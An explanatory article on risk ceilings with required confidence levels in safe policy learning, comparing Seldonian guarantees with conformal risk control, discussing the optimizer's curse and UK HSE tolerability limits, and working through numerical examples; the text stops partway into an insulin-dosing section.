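# Risk ceilings with a required confidence level in safe policy learning

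## Learned policies, risk ceilings and estimated risk

A risk ceiling with a required confidence level is a condition for releasing a decision rule learned from data. The user sets the highest acceptable risk and the level of confidence required that the learned rule stays under it. If the data don't support that level of confidence, the algorithm returns no new rule. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call algorithms with such a guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Safety regulators have used risk ceilings for longer, first in nuclear power and then across industry, and they also have to apply them without knowing exactly how large the risk is.

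### Policies, episodes and costs

A policy is a rule for choosing actions according to the situation. Here an algorithm learns the rule from data. In one example from Thomas and colleagues, the policy sets how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. An episode is one complete run of a policy, which in this example is one day. Some papers call an episode a "trajectory" or "history".

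Each episode earns a reward for doing the task well and incurs a cost for whatever the user wants to avoid. For insulin dosing, the cost measures how much hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) occurred that day. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) study simulated robots that must reach a goal among hazards, and the cost is the number of safety violations in an episode of up to 1,000 time steps. A user can also simply set the cost to 1 if harm occurred during the episode and 0 if it did not.

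The true risk of a policy is its expected cost in use, the average that an endless run of episodes would approach. With the 1-or-0 scoring, it is the probability that an episode is harmful. Because it is an average, it is a poor guide to how bad the worst episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

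Nobody observes true risk directly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the learner's task in terms of the "true, unknown dynamics", meaning how the world actually responds to actions. The learner has only a finite set of episodes, from which it computes an estimated risk, in the simplest case the average cost in the sample. This estimate varies from test to test even though the true risk stays the same. If a policy does harm in 1.5% of episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes will show 15 harmful ones on average, but in about 95 tests out of 100 the count will fall between 8 and 22.

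The problem is often worse because the data come from a different policy. In the insulin example, the data are records of days under the patient's existing treatment, and the algorithm must infer from them what a new treatment would have done.

### A budget on an estimate

The ordinary way to build safety into a learned policy comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm improves a policy by pursuing reward. The user adds a cost budget, and the problem becomes:

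maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) its expected reward, C(π) its true risk and d the budget. This formulation adequately states what the user wants, but no algorithm can evaluate C(π), so in practice the algorithm enforces Ĉ(π) ≤ d, where Ĉ(π) is an estimate of C(π). This inequality doesn't account for how much data the estimate is based on, so an average over ten episodes counts the same as an average over ten million.

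Many algorithms do not strictly enforce even this constraint. They turn the budget into a penalty and maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), again using estimates of R and C. The weight λ grows while the estimated cost is over budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that, with the kind of function approximation these algorithms use, the penalty guides the search but does not guarantee that the final policy meets the budget.

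Their measurements support this. They ran policies trained by five standard algorithms for 100 fresh episodes each. The one navigation task that all five attempted had a cost budget of 25. Three of the algorithms performed the task well but had mean costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget. A fourth averaged 55. Only CPO (constrained policy optimisation) stayed under budget, at 19, but it had largely stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best three. The study does not separate overshoot due to bad estimates from overshoot due to a search that never settled on a compliant policy, and I would not read it as a measurement of either.

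Thomas and colleagues found a similar failure in their insulin study, which used a penalty instead of a budget. Across 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism, a standard algorithm often proposed treatments that increased hypoglycaemia, even though its reward function penalised hypoglycaemia. It also changed the patient's treatment every time, no matter how little data it had.

### Why the chosen policy looks safer than it is

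Sampling error alone would make some risk estimates too high and others too low, but a learning algorithm compares many policies and keeps one whose estimated risk is low. That estimate may be low because the policy is safe or because the sample happened to contain few harms, and the algorithm cannot distinguish these cases. Selection therefore favors policies whose risk is underestimated as well as policies that are safe, so the true risk of the chosen policy tends to be higher than the estimate.

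Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved the general result that when the option with the highest estimated value is chosen, its true value is on average lower than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. In their example, quoted in an online entry titled *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. When the option with the lowest estimated risk is chosen, the error goes the other way, and the lowest of three such estimates averages 0.85 standard deviations below the true risk.

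The effect grows with more candidates. Suppose the ceiling is 1% and twenty policies each have a true risk of 1.5%, so none should pass. Each policy gets its own test of 1,000 episodes and has about a 12% chance of showing ten or fewer harms, which would put its estimated risk at or below the ceiling. At least one of the twenty will do so about 92% of the time, and the lowest count averages about eight. An algorithm that keeps the policy with the lowest estimate will therefore usually report a risk of about 0.8% when the true risk is 1.5%. The bias is smaller when the policies share the same test data, because their errors are then correlated, and it almost vanishes when one policy is far safer than the others.

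The same thing happens inside training. Many algorithms keep a running prediction of the future cost of each action, and update it using the lowest predicted cost among the actions available next. If Q is the true future cost and ε a random error that averages zero, then

E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

so the lowest prediction is too low on average. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, checked this for two standard algorithms by comparing predicted costs with averages over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low across the environments they tried. Dangerous situations then look safe, and the policy heads into them for the reward. This evidence concerns predictions during training, so it does not give the size of the error in a finished policy.

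Work on policies meant to produce a benefit gives an idea of how large that error can get. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A common evaluation method, which uses a fitted model to predict unobserved outcomes, still estimated gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers they surveyed, 53 relied on this type of method.

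A more accurate model does not reliably solve the problem. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the search can exploit the errors of even a model that fits its training data very well. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) likewise finds that evaluating a policy on the data that produced it overstates its value in use. Fresh data remove the part of this overstatement that comes from chance, but Bastani and colleagues show that they do not remove systematic error in a model that fills in missing outcomes. A safety test therefore needs data that the search has not seen and an estimate that does not depend on a biased model.

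### Where ceilings come from

The budget of 25 in the robot experiments is a benchmark setting, but regulators have to justify their numbers to the people who bear the risk. The British tolerability-of-risk framework is one of the better-documented attempts to do this. It began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of safety at work, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992.

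HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) separates "tolerable" from "acceptable". People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate one for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general, with three regions:

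| Region | How HSE treats the risk | Individual risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Rules the activity out whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| Tolerable | Allows it for its benefits, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Between the limits above and below |
| Broadly acceptable | Usually asks for no further action | Below 1 in 1,000,000 for workers and public alike |

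The limit for members of the public is ten times stricter because others impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society".

These figures are guidelines, and HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite". Risks in most industries are well below them. In construction, for example, the annual death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. Public concern about a hazard, rather than the individual limit, often determines whether the risk is tolerable. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

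The framework is still in force. HSE says on its website that the principles have not changed, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses nuclear sites, restates the same limits in its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

A risk ceiling in a learning algorithm corresponds roughly to the boundary between the tolerable and unacceptable regions. Under the British scheme, a firm below the upper limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Nothing requires an algorithm that maximises reward under a ceiling to do this, and it will take on risk up to the ceiling if that increases reward.

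The units also differ. HSE limits a person's yearly risk of death, while a learning algorithm usually counts harm per episode. For someone who goes through one episode a day, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 3.65 million per episode. A ceiling of 1% of episodes would permit three or four harmful days a year, which could be sensible for a brief spell of low blood sugar but would be far too high for death.

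### Four harms in 1,000 episodes

In this example, each episode of a policy is either harmful or not, and the harm is mild enough for a risk ceiling of 1% to make sense. The user also sets a confidence level of 95%, so the permitted error rate, δ, is 5%. This is the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm releases a policy whose true risk is above the ceiling. The policy then runs for 1,000 test episodes that were not used to choose it, under the conditions of real use. Four of the episodes are harmful.

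The policy produced four harms in 1,000 episodes, so its estimated risk is 0.4%, less than half the 1% ceiling. An algorithm that applies the ceiling only to the estimate would release the policy, but it would also do so after four harms in 401 episodes, which is much weaker evidence. A policy with a true risk of exactly 1% would produce ten harms in 1,000 episodes on average, but it would sometimes produce only four. To meet the required confidence level, that result must be rare enough that an upper bound on the risk, calculated from the four harms at 95% confidence, falls below 1%.

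Even if a learned policy passes a test for a 1% risk ceiling at 95% confidence, it is unclear whether the 95% describes that particular policy or the procedure that approved it, and what must be true of the test episodes for the guarantee to hold. A safety regulator, who expects a cautious case when the risk is uncertain, might not accept this standard as conservative.

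## What the required confidence level promises

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure that approved the policy. If the same algorithm ran on many separate data sets, it would release a policy above the ceiling in at most about 5% of the runs. Thomas and colleagues ask only for a high probability because, in general, nobody can guarantee that a learning algorithm will never produce harmful behaviour. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of that work, explains what the probability refers to.

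### The constraint, symbol by symbol

A Seldonian algorithm satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- D is the data, meaning the complete data set that the algorithm receives and not a single episode.
- a is the learning algorithm, treated as a function that turns a data set into a policy. Any random numbers it uses count as part of D.
- a(D) is the policy that comes out.
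- g measures undesirable behaviour. The user defines it so that any value above zero is unacceptable. For a risk ceiling d, g(π) = C(π) − d, the true risk minus the ceiling.
- δ is the permitted error rate.

The policy a(D) is random only because it depends on the data D, and once the data are in, g(a(D)) is a fixed but unknown number. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each collect their own data set from the same kind of patients and run the same algorithm, with a ceiling of 1% and δ at 5%. On average, at most 50 will receive a policy whose true risk is above 1%. Thomas and colleagues compare this to "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees in learning theory, where the high probability also refers to the draw of the data.

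Some of the hospitals will receive no policy, only the answer "no solution found" (NSF), which the framework counts as acceptable by setting g(NSF) ≤ 0. The 5% is therefore a share of all runs, including those that release no policy. An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy every constraint, so Thomas and colleagues rely on the designer's objective to give such an algorithm a low value. They also note that NSF only makes sense where a fallback is available, such as continuing the patient's existing treatment. If a new decision rule is unavoidable, their formulation may not be usable.

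### A constraint on the algorithm

Ordinary machine learning searches for the policy π with the highest value of some objective f(π). The Seldonian optimisation problem is a search over algorithms:

maximise f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i = 1, …, n

The algorithm's designer has to solve this problem before any user supplies data. Thomas and colleagues present this as the main practical benefit. A doctor who wants to limit harm with an ordinary algorithm must find the right penalty weight or work out which policies to exclude, and both require knowing how each policy would behave. With a Seldonian algorithm, the doctor supplies g and δ and does not need to know the value of g for any policy.

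The doctor only needs to be able to recognise a bad outcome when it happens. In the insulin study, the ceiling was the amount of low blood sugar under the patient's current treatment, so g(π) was the new policy's risk minus the old policy's risk.

Finding the best algorithm that meets the constraints is generally intractable. An algorithm therefore counts as "Seldonian" if it meets the constraints, even if it is mediocre at maximising f.

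### Two probabilities

When g itself contains a probability, the user sets two probability limits, which are easy to confuse. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. The worst error is a false negative, calling a malignant tumour benign. The user might define g so that g ≤ 0 only if the probability of a false negative is at most 0.1%. This limit applies to the finished classifier's errors on future patients. The user also sets δ, perhaps at 5%, to limit the chance of drawing training data from which the algorithm learns a classifier whose false negative probability exceeds 0.1%.

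In the running example, the 1% ceiling is part of g and the 5% is δ. Lowering one is not a substitute for lowering the other. If the user lowers δ to 1%, the algorithm will need stronger evidence before it releases a policy, but the released policy may still harm one patient in a hundred. If the user instead lowers the ceiling to 0.1% and keeps δ at 5%, acceptable policies must be much safer, but the algorithm may still release an unacceptable one in up to 5% of runs. The constraint also doesn't account for how far a policy exceeds the ceiling. Under the 1% ceiling, releasing a policy with a true risk of 1.01% counts as one error, and so does releasing a policy with a true risk of 40%.

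The term "confidence level" is also confusing because papers use it for different things. Thomas and colleagues sometimes use it for δ, so a smaller "confidence level" means more confidence. A 2026 paper on conformal policy learning, discussed below, uses the term for its ceiling on harm.

### Two formulations that fail

Two other constraints look more natural, and Thomas and colleagues reject both. Let S be the set of safe policies, those whose true risk is under the ceiling. The obvious demand is to choose the policy π with the highest reward subject to

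Pr(π ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ

But a given policy is either in S or not. Its true risk does not vary, so the probability is always 0 or 1, and requiring 95% is the same as requiring certainty. The constraint reduces to "choose a policy from S", which is no help to a user who doesn't know what S contains.

The other option is to replace the probability with a degree of belief based on the data:

B(π ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ

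Under this approach, the algorithm may choose any policy that the data support as safe with 95% confidence. Thomas and colleagues mainly object that the error rate can grow with the number of policies. If there are N policies and each unsafe one has a probability of up to δ of looking safe, the probability of returning an unsafe policy can be as high as min(1, Nδ). Their minor objection is that the set of permitted policies varies with the data, although the designer's goals presumably do not.

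Suppose there are five unsafe policies, each with its own test data and a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 23%, and with twenty policies it rises to 64%. If the unsafe policies also earn the most reward, which is plausible when caution reduces reward, the algorithm will choose one whenever one passes. This is the optimizer's curse again, now affecting confidence bounds instead of estimates. A neural network has so many possible settings that Nδ, the upper limit on the chance that an unsafe policy passes, is useless.

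The objection applies to beliefs based on confidence bounds calculated for one policy at a time. It does not apply to a Bayesian who starts from a correct prior, though a correct prior is hard to obtain. The Seldonian constraint avoids the problem by applying the probability to a(D), the policy that the algorithm returns. The allowed 5% chance of failure must therefore include the effect of choosing among policies, however many the algorithm considers. The algorithm usually meets this requirement by testing a single candidate on held-out data.

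### Several constraints at once

In the Seldonian optimisation problem, "for each i" is outside the probability, so each constraint must hold with its own probability of at least 1 − δᵢ. The definition does not directly require that all of them hold together, and the probability of at least one breach can be as high as the sum of the δᵢ. If an insulin policy has one limit on low blood sugar and another on high blood sugar, each with δ = 5%, the definition guarantees only that both limits hold with a probability of at least 90%. With ten such constraints, the guaranteed probability falls to 50%.

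A user who wants a joint guarantee can put both limits into one constraint by defining g as the larger of g₁ and g₂, with a single δ. The designer can then divide δ between the parts. Thomas and colleagues did this when they predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exam scores. They wanted the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by no more than 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. This is really two conditions, since the difference must not be above 0.05 or below −0.05, and each one received half of δ. Three standard methods tended to overpredict the men's grades and underpredict the women's, and the two Seldonian variants did not. (The probability is "about" 95% because these variants assume that an average is normally distributed, which makes them quasi-Seldonian.)

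Adding up the error rates is often too pessimistic. An algorithm might propose one policy and release it only if it passes a separate test for every constraint, on data not used to choose it. A policy that breaks the low blood sugar limit would then be released only if it passed the low blood sugar test by mistake, which has probability at most δ₁ regardless of the other tests. The same reasoning applies to each constraint, so the chance of releasing a policy that breaks any of them is at most the largest δᵢ. For this kind of algorithm, dividing δ among the tests is an extra precaution that requires more data.

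### Chance constraints

Operations researchers have put probabilities into constraints since Charnes and Cooper's work in the 1950s. Their chance constraints have the form

Pr(h(π, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

which looks almost the same as the Seldonian one. W stands for whatever the policy will meet in the future. For a robot it might be the building that the robot has to work in, with h above zero if the robot would injure someone there. The policy is fixed, the future is random, and the user knows the distribution of W. With that knowledge the user can work out which policies are safe before looking at any data.

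A chance constraint corresponds to the ceiling inside g. For example, "at most 1% of episodes are harmful" is a chance constraint on a policy. If the distribution of episodes were known, the true risk could be calculated and δ would be unnecessary. The Seldonian constraint has a second probability because the user has only a sample.

Some methods relax the assumption of a known distribution by assuming only that it belongs to a known set of distributions, and others by working from samples. Thomas and colleagues find that these methods tend to need other strong assumptions, mainly that the objective and the set of permitted solutions are convex, which rules out solutions that are best only among their neighbors. They know of none that could handle even a simple regression with a fairness limit like the one on student grades.

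### Bounding the average instead

Conformal methods also start from a sample and an unknown distribution, but most of them make a different promise. They set a threshold by comparing a new case with past ones. They need the cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on generating controllers from written requirements, describes the version for risk, called conformal risk control. The user has a setting that makes decisions more or less cautious, and a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as caution increases. The method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies a slightly inflated average. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives the formula:

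(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on past cases at that setting, and α is the user's limit. The added 1 treats the next case as if it will be as bad as possible. The guarantee is

E[Lₙ₊₁] ≤ α

The expectation covers both the past cases and the new one. Unlike the Seldonian constraint, it therefore averages over good and bad data sets.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 past episodes and α is 1%. The method picks the least cautious setting that leaves no more than nine harmful episodes, because (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%. If the true risk falls smoothly as caution increases, policies chosen this way have an average true risk of 10/1,001, which only just meets the guarantee. But the chosen policy's true risk is above 1% on about 46% of data sets. A Seldonian algorithm with δ at 5% would exceed the 1% limit on at most 5% of data sets.

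Some conformal methods limit risk with high probability, not just on average. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of software that confirms a safety step in surgical videos, compares methods that control risk only in expectation over the calibration set (the past cases that set the threshold) with PAC versions that certify it with high probability. *CARE* limits invented statements on average, using the formula above, and limits omissions with high probability, using a method called Learn Then Test. Two papers from 2026 apply conformal methods to policies, and both bound an average.

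### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁ that promises more reward but has an unknown risk. They assume that the true risk of π₀ is within the user's limit α. Their method finds out how far the new policy can move away from the safe one, in these steps:

1. Run the safe policy and record its actions and losses.
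2. Define a family of policies between the two by capping the optimised one. For every action, the capped policy's probability is proportional to the smaller of π₁'s probability and β times π₀'s probability. If the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time, the optimised policy takes it 40% of the time and β is 5, the cap cuts the 40% to 5% before rescaling. A tiny β gives back the safe policy and a huge β gives the optimised one.
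3. Estimate the risk of each capped policy from the safe policy's records, by giving more weight to actions that the capped policy would take more often. This is possible because the algorithm can calculate how often each policy takes each action, even though the consequences are unknown.
4. Increase β from its lowest value. At each value, add up the weighted losses and a worst-case loss for the next, unseen action. Stop when the total goes over α, and keep the last β that was within it.
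5. In use, draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with a probability that depends on the cap, or else draw again.

The search in step 4 tries values of β from safe to risky and stops at the first failure. This guards against the optimizer's curse because the search can't skip over a value that fails and choose a riskier one that looks good by chance.

The resulting guarantee is

E[L] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

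where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one observation is replaced by another. This extra term matters most for strict limits. With α at 1%, B at 1 and ε at 1%, the bound is 1.99%, nearly double what the user asked for. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations. It further requires that the situations the policy meets do not change over time.

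One of the four sets of experiments by Prinster and colleagues tests an extension of conformal risk control and involves no change of policy. They split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, stayed at or below the limit for every limit from 0.5% to 10%, and the method kept at least as many true claims as its competitors. Learn Then Test removed more true claims because it provides a high-probability guarantee.

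The other three experiments tested policy control:

- In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which records to learn from next, the limit on infeasible choices was 20%. The method held the violation rate to this limit on three data sets, and prediction error still fell. Sometimes it fell further than without the limit.
- In a search for better sequences, built to resemble protein design, more than 80% of the proposals became infeasible without control. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.
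- In a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a limit of 40%, the method stayed well under the limit. A standard method exceeded it at all three settings that the team tried.

These generous limits, which allow violation rates of 20% to 60%, are reasonable here because an infeasible sequence wastes a trial but injures nobody. However, the results provide little evidence about a ceiling of 1%, because the weighted estimate would then depend on only a few harmful episodes.

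Prinster and colleagues compare their method with Seldonian algorithms. They note that a guarantee on the average permits occasional violations, that a high-probability guarantee is more conservative, and that neither is strictly better. They add that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the policy it returns, while their method can take an unsafe policy that somebody else trained and constrain it until its expected risk is acceptable.

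### Conformal Policy Learning

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, address decisions about whether to treat a person. They count a treatment as harmful if the person has a bad outcome with it and would have had a good outcome without it. The guarantee is that, for a new person,

Pr(the policy treats the person and the treatment harms them) ≤ α

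This probability covers both the data used for learning and the new person, so it is again an average over data sets. If the policy is applied to 1,000 people with α at 2.5%, the expected number harmed is at most 25.

The difficulty is that nobody ever observes this kind of harm. Each person in an experiment either receives the treatment or does not, and the other outcome remains unknown. For an experiment that assigns treatment by coin toss, the method works as follows:

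1. Use part of the data to train models that predict each person's outcome with and without treatment.
2. In the rest of the data, mark people as "possibly harmed" if they received the treatment and did badly, or did not receive it and did well. Anyone whom the treatment harms, or would have harmed, gets this mark in either group. Many others get it too, so the count is too high.
3. Reduce the excess by choosing which people to count. For each type of person, keep only the treated or only the untreated, whichever group the models predict will have fewer marks.
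4. Rank people by predicted benefit relative to predicted worst-case harm. For the new person, count the marked people who rank at least as well, add one, and divide by the number of people kept plus one. The result is a p-value.
5. Treat the new person if the p-value is at most α. One version also requires that the models predict a benefit.

With 999 people kept and α at 2.5%, the method treats a new person if no more than 24 marked people rank at least as well, because (24 + 1)/1,000 is 2.5%. Jin and Egami prove that in randomised experiments the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the prediction models are poor, since poor models only make the ranking less useful. Without random assignment, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if either the model of outcomes or the model of who gets treated is right.

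The limit applies to the harm rate among everyone, treated or not. A policy that treats a random 2.5% of people satisfies it even if the treatment harms everyone who receives it. The guarantee does not limit the harm rate among the treated, which a patient about to be treated would probably want to know.

In simulations with a 10% limit, Jin and Egami compared two versions of their method with three alternatives, using 500 to 2,000 people for learning and 200 runs for each setting. Both versions kept the average harm rate at or below 10%, while the three alternatives exceeded it by a wide margin. The comparison put the alternatives at a disadvantage, since one was not designed to limit harm and another assumes that people who do well with treatment also tend to do well without it, the opposite of the pattern in the simulations. In a separate test without random assignment, where both prediction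 models were wrong, the new method also exceeded its limit, though moderately.

They then applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed in. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation. The harm limit was 2.5%, and 667 people were set aside to evaluate the policies:

| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Share with a good outcome |
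|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Jin and Egami, best outcomes | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
| Jin and Egami, most people treated | 615 | 2.07% | 25.0% |

The version that aims for the best outcomes left out 62 people, which brought the estimated harm rate just under the limit, to 2.47%, and kept most of the benefit. But that estimate has a standard error of 0.94 percentage points, so an approximate 95% upper bound is about 4.0%. For the other version, the bound is about 3.5%. Neither policy would pass a test that required 95% confidence in a true harm rate under 2.5%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which didn't promise that level of confidence, and the harm estimate is designed to err on the high side. Meeting a required confidence level would take much more evidence.

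### A breach on one data set in three

Suppose a method has a ceiling of 1%. It produces a policy with a true risk of 0.5% on two data sets out of three, and one with a true risk of 1.8% on the third. The average risk is 0.93%, so the method meets a conformal guarantee with α at 1%. But it falls far short of a Seldonian guarantee with δ at 5%, because its policy exceeds the ceiling on 33% of data sets.

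A method can also satisfy the Seldonian constraint but violate a conformal guarantee. Suppose a different method produces a policy with a true risk of 0.9% on 96 data sets out of 100 and 30% on the other four. Its error rate is 4%, so it satisfies the Seldonian constraint, but its average risk is 2.06%, just over twice the limit of a conformal guarantee at 1%.

Which guarantee is better depends on how many policies will be learned. A health service that learns a separate policy for each of 100,000 patients, and cares about the total number of harmful episodes, should prefer the method that averages 0.93%, even though a third of the patients would have a policy above the ceiling. If a manufacturer uses the same method to learn one policy for all its customers from one data set, then before it collects the data it has a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy whose risk is nearly twice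 the ceiling. All its customers would then face that risk, with no safer policies from other data sets to offset it.

Each guarantee implies a weak form of the other. If the average risk is at most α, the probability that the risk exceeds a ceiling d is at most α/d, by Markov's inequality. To get 95% confidence in a 1% ceiling this way, the user would have to set α at 0.05%, a twentieth of the ceiling. Conversely, a Seldonian algorithm with a 1% ceiling and δ at 5% could, in 5% of runs, release a policy that always does harm. The average risk could then be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.95%, almost all of it from the runs in which the algorithm was wrong.

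## How an algorithm selects a policy and tests it

Seldonian algorithms usually search for a policy on one part of the data and test it on another. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced this procedure for learned policies, and many later algorithms use it.

### Split, search, test, decide

The algorithm starts with a fixed set of episodes, a risk ceiling and a permitted error rate δ. It then takes four steps:

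1. It splits the episodes at random into a search set and a test set.
2. It uses the search set to choose a single candidate policy, one that it predicts will earn a high reward and pass the test.
3. It uses the test set to compute an upper confidence bound for the candidate. This is a number that is at least as high as the true risk in a share 1 − δ of repeated samples.
4. If the bound is no higher than the ceiling, it releases the candidate. Otherwise it answers NSF, and the user keeps the existing policy.

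Steps 3 and 4 are the safety test, and they keep the error rate at or below δ however the search worked. An error means releasing a candidate whose true risk is above the ceiling. Such a candidate can pass only if the bound falls below its true risk, which has a probability of at most δ. A bad search does make NSF more likely.

Suppose the ceiling is 1%, δ is 5%, and the user has 375 episodes, with 75 for the search and 300 for the test. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the test episodes come from the candidate itself. A policy with a true risk of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of causing no harms in 300 episodes and a 20% chance of causing at most one. Because δ is 5%, the candidate can pass only if it causes no harms in the test.

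Safe policies often fail this test. A policy with a true risk of 0.5%, half the ceiling, has a clean record only 22% of the time, so the algorithm returns NSF in 78% of runs. Even a policy with a true risk of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. NSF means the evidence was too weak to release the candidate, which may still be safe.

### Why only one candidate reaches the test

If an algorithm skips the split and tests two policies on the whole data set, its error rate can double from 5% to 10%. The rate reaches 10% if both policies are unsafe and no sample makes both look safe. If the two policies behave almost identically, they pass or fail together and the rate stays near 5%. The designer doesn't know which case applies, so has to allow for 10%.

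With a separate test set, the search can reject a million policies before one is tested. The main alternative is to test every candidate on all the data and divide δ among them. If δ is 5%, two candidates would get 2.5% each, which keeps the total chance of error at or below 5%. This avoids setting data aside for the search, but every test becomes stricter as the list of candidates grows. The list must also be finite and fixed in advance, which rules out an unrestricted search over the settings of a neural network.

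### High-confidence policy improvement

The 2015 algorithm uses a performance floor instead of a risk ceiling. The user chooses the floor ρ₋ and a probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy with expected performance below ρ₋ must be at most δ. Performance runs from 0 to 1. If a harmless episode scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0, a floor of 0.99 is the same as a risk ceiling of 1%.

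All the episodes come from policies already in use. The algorithm reweights them to estimate what a new policy would have achieved, much as conformal policy control does. This technique is called importance sampling.

Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the episodes in the search set and four fifths in the test set. They present this split as a practical choice and do not derive it. Giving the test more data makes sense because a rough search may still find an improvement, but an imprecise test will reject almost any policy.

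Any learning algorithm could supply the candidate. Theirs takes advantage of knowing exactly what test the candidate will face. It gives each policy π a score:

- if the predicted lower bound on π's performance is at least ρ₋, the score is π's predicted performance
- otherwise, the score is the predicted lower bound itself

The search returns the policy with the highest score. This is the best performer among the policies that look likely to pass or, if there are none, the policy that comes closest. The predicted bound is an estimate of the bound that the test set will give. The test set is four times as large as the search set, and the margin for error in a typical bound shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. A bound based on the search set alone would therefore have about twice the margin and would reject many policies that could pass.

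With few episodes, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the search set and then fails the test. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, but here it leads to a wasted attempt instead of an unsafe release. One remedy is to keep the candidate close to the existing policy by mixing the two in a proportion α. If α is 0.5 and the existing policy takes an action 40% of the time, the candidate must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, which means repeatedly searching on most of the search set and checking the result on the rest.

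### Mountain Car

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They set δ at 5% and the floor at the initial policy's estimated performance. They compared a strict bound, which requires no assumption about the shape of the data, with two approximate bounds, one from Student's t-test and one from bootstrapping (resampling the data to see how much the average varies).

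With 50 episodes, the strict bound never allowed a change of policy in 100 trials. It produced improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when combined with cross-validation. The approximate bounds needed less data, and with 5,000 episodes all three versions moved straight to an optimal policy.

The reported error rates come from an incremental version of the algorithm, which repeatedly runs the best policy that has passed so far, adds the new episodes to the data, and looks for another improvement. In Mountain Car, it wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time with every type of bound, when 5% was allowed. It made no errors in a small grid navigation task or in a marketing task that used real data from a Fortune 20 company. The marketing results average only ten trials, however, so the lack of errors there is weak evidence.

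The incremental version also learned faster. With 200 episodes and an approximate bound, it reached an average performance of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single run of the procedure. Better policies generate data about good behaviour, which makes it easier to prove that a still better policy is safe. However, the version that produced these results reuses old test episodes in later tests, so the formal guarantee no longer fully applies after the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues accepted this because they expected the strict bound's safety margin to be much larger than the error added by reuse, and the low error rates are consistent with that.

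### Insulin dosing in simulation

The 2019 diabetes experiment used the same kind of guarantee but did not split the data. A formula sets the dose of insulin before each meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

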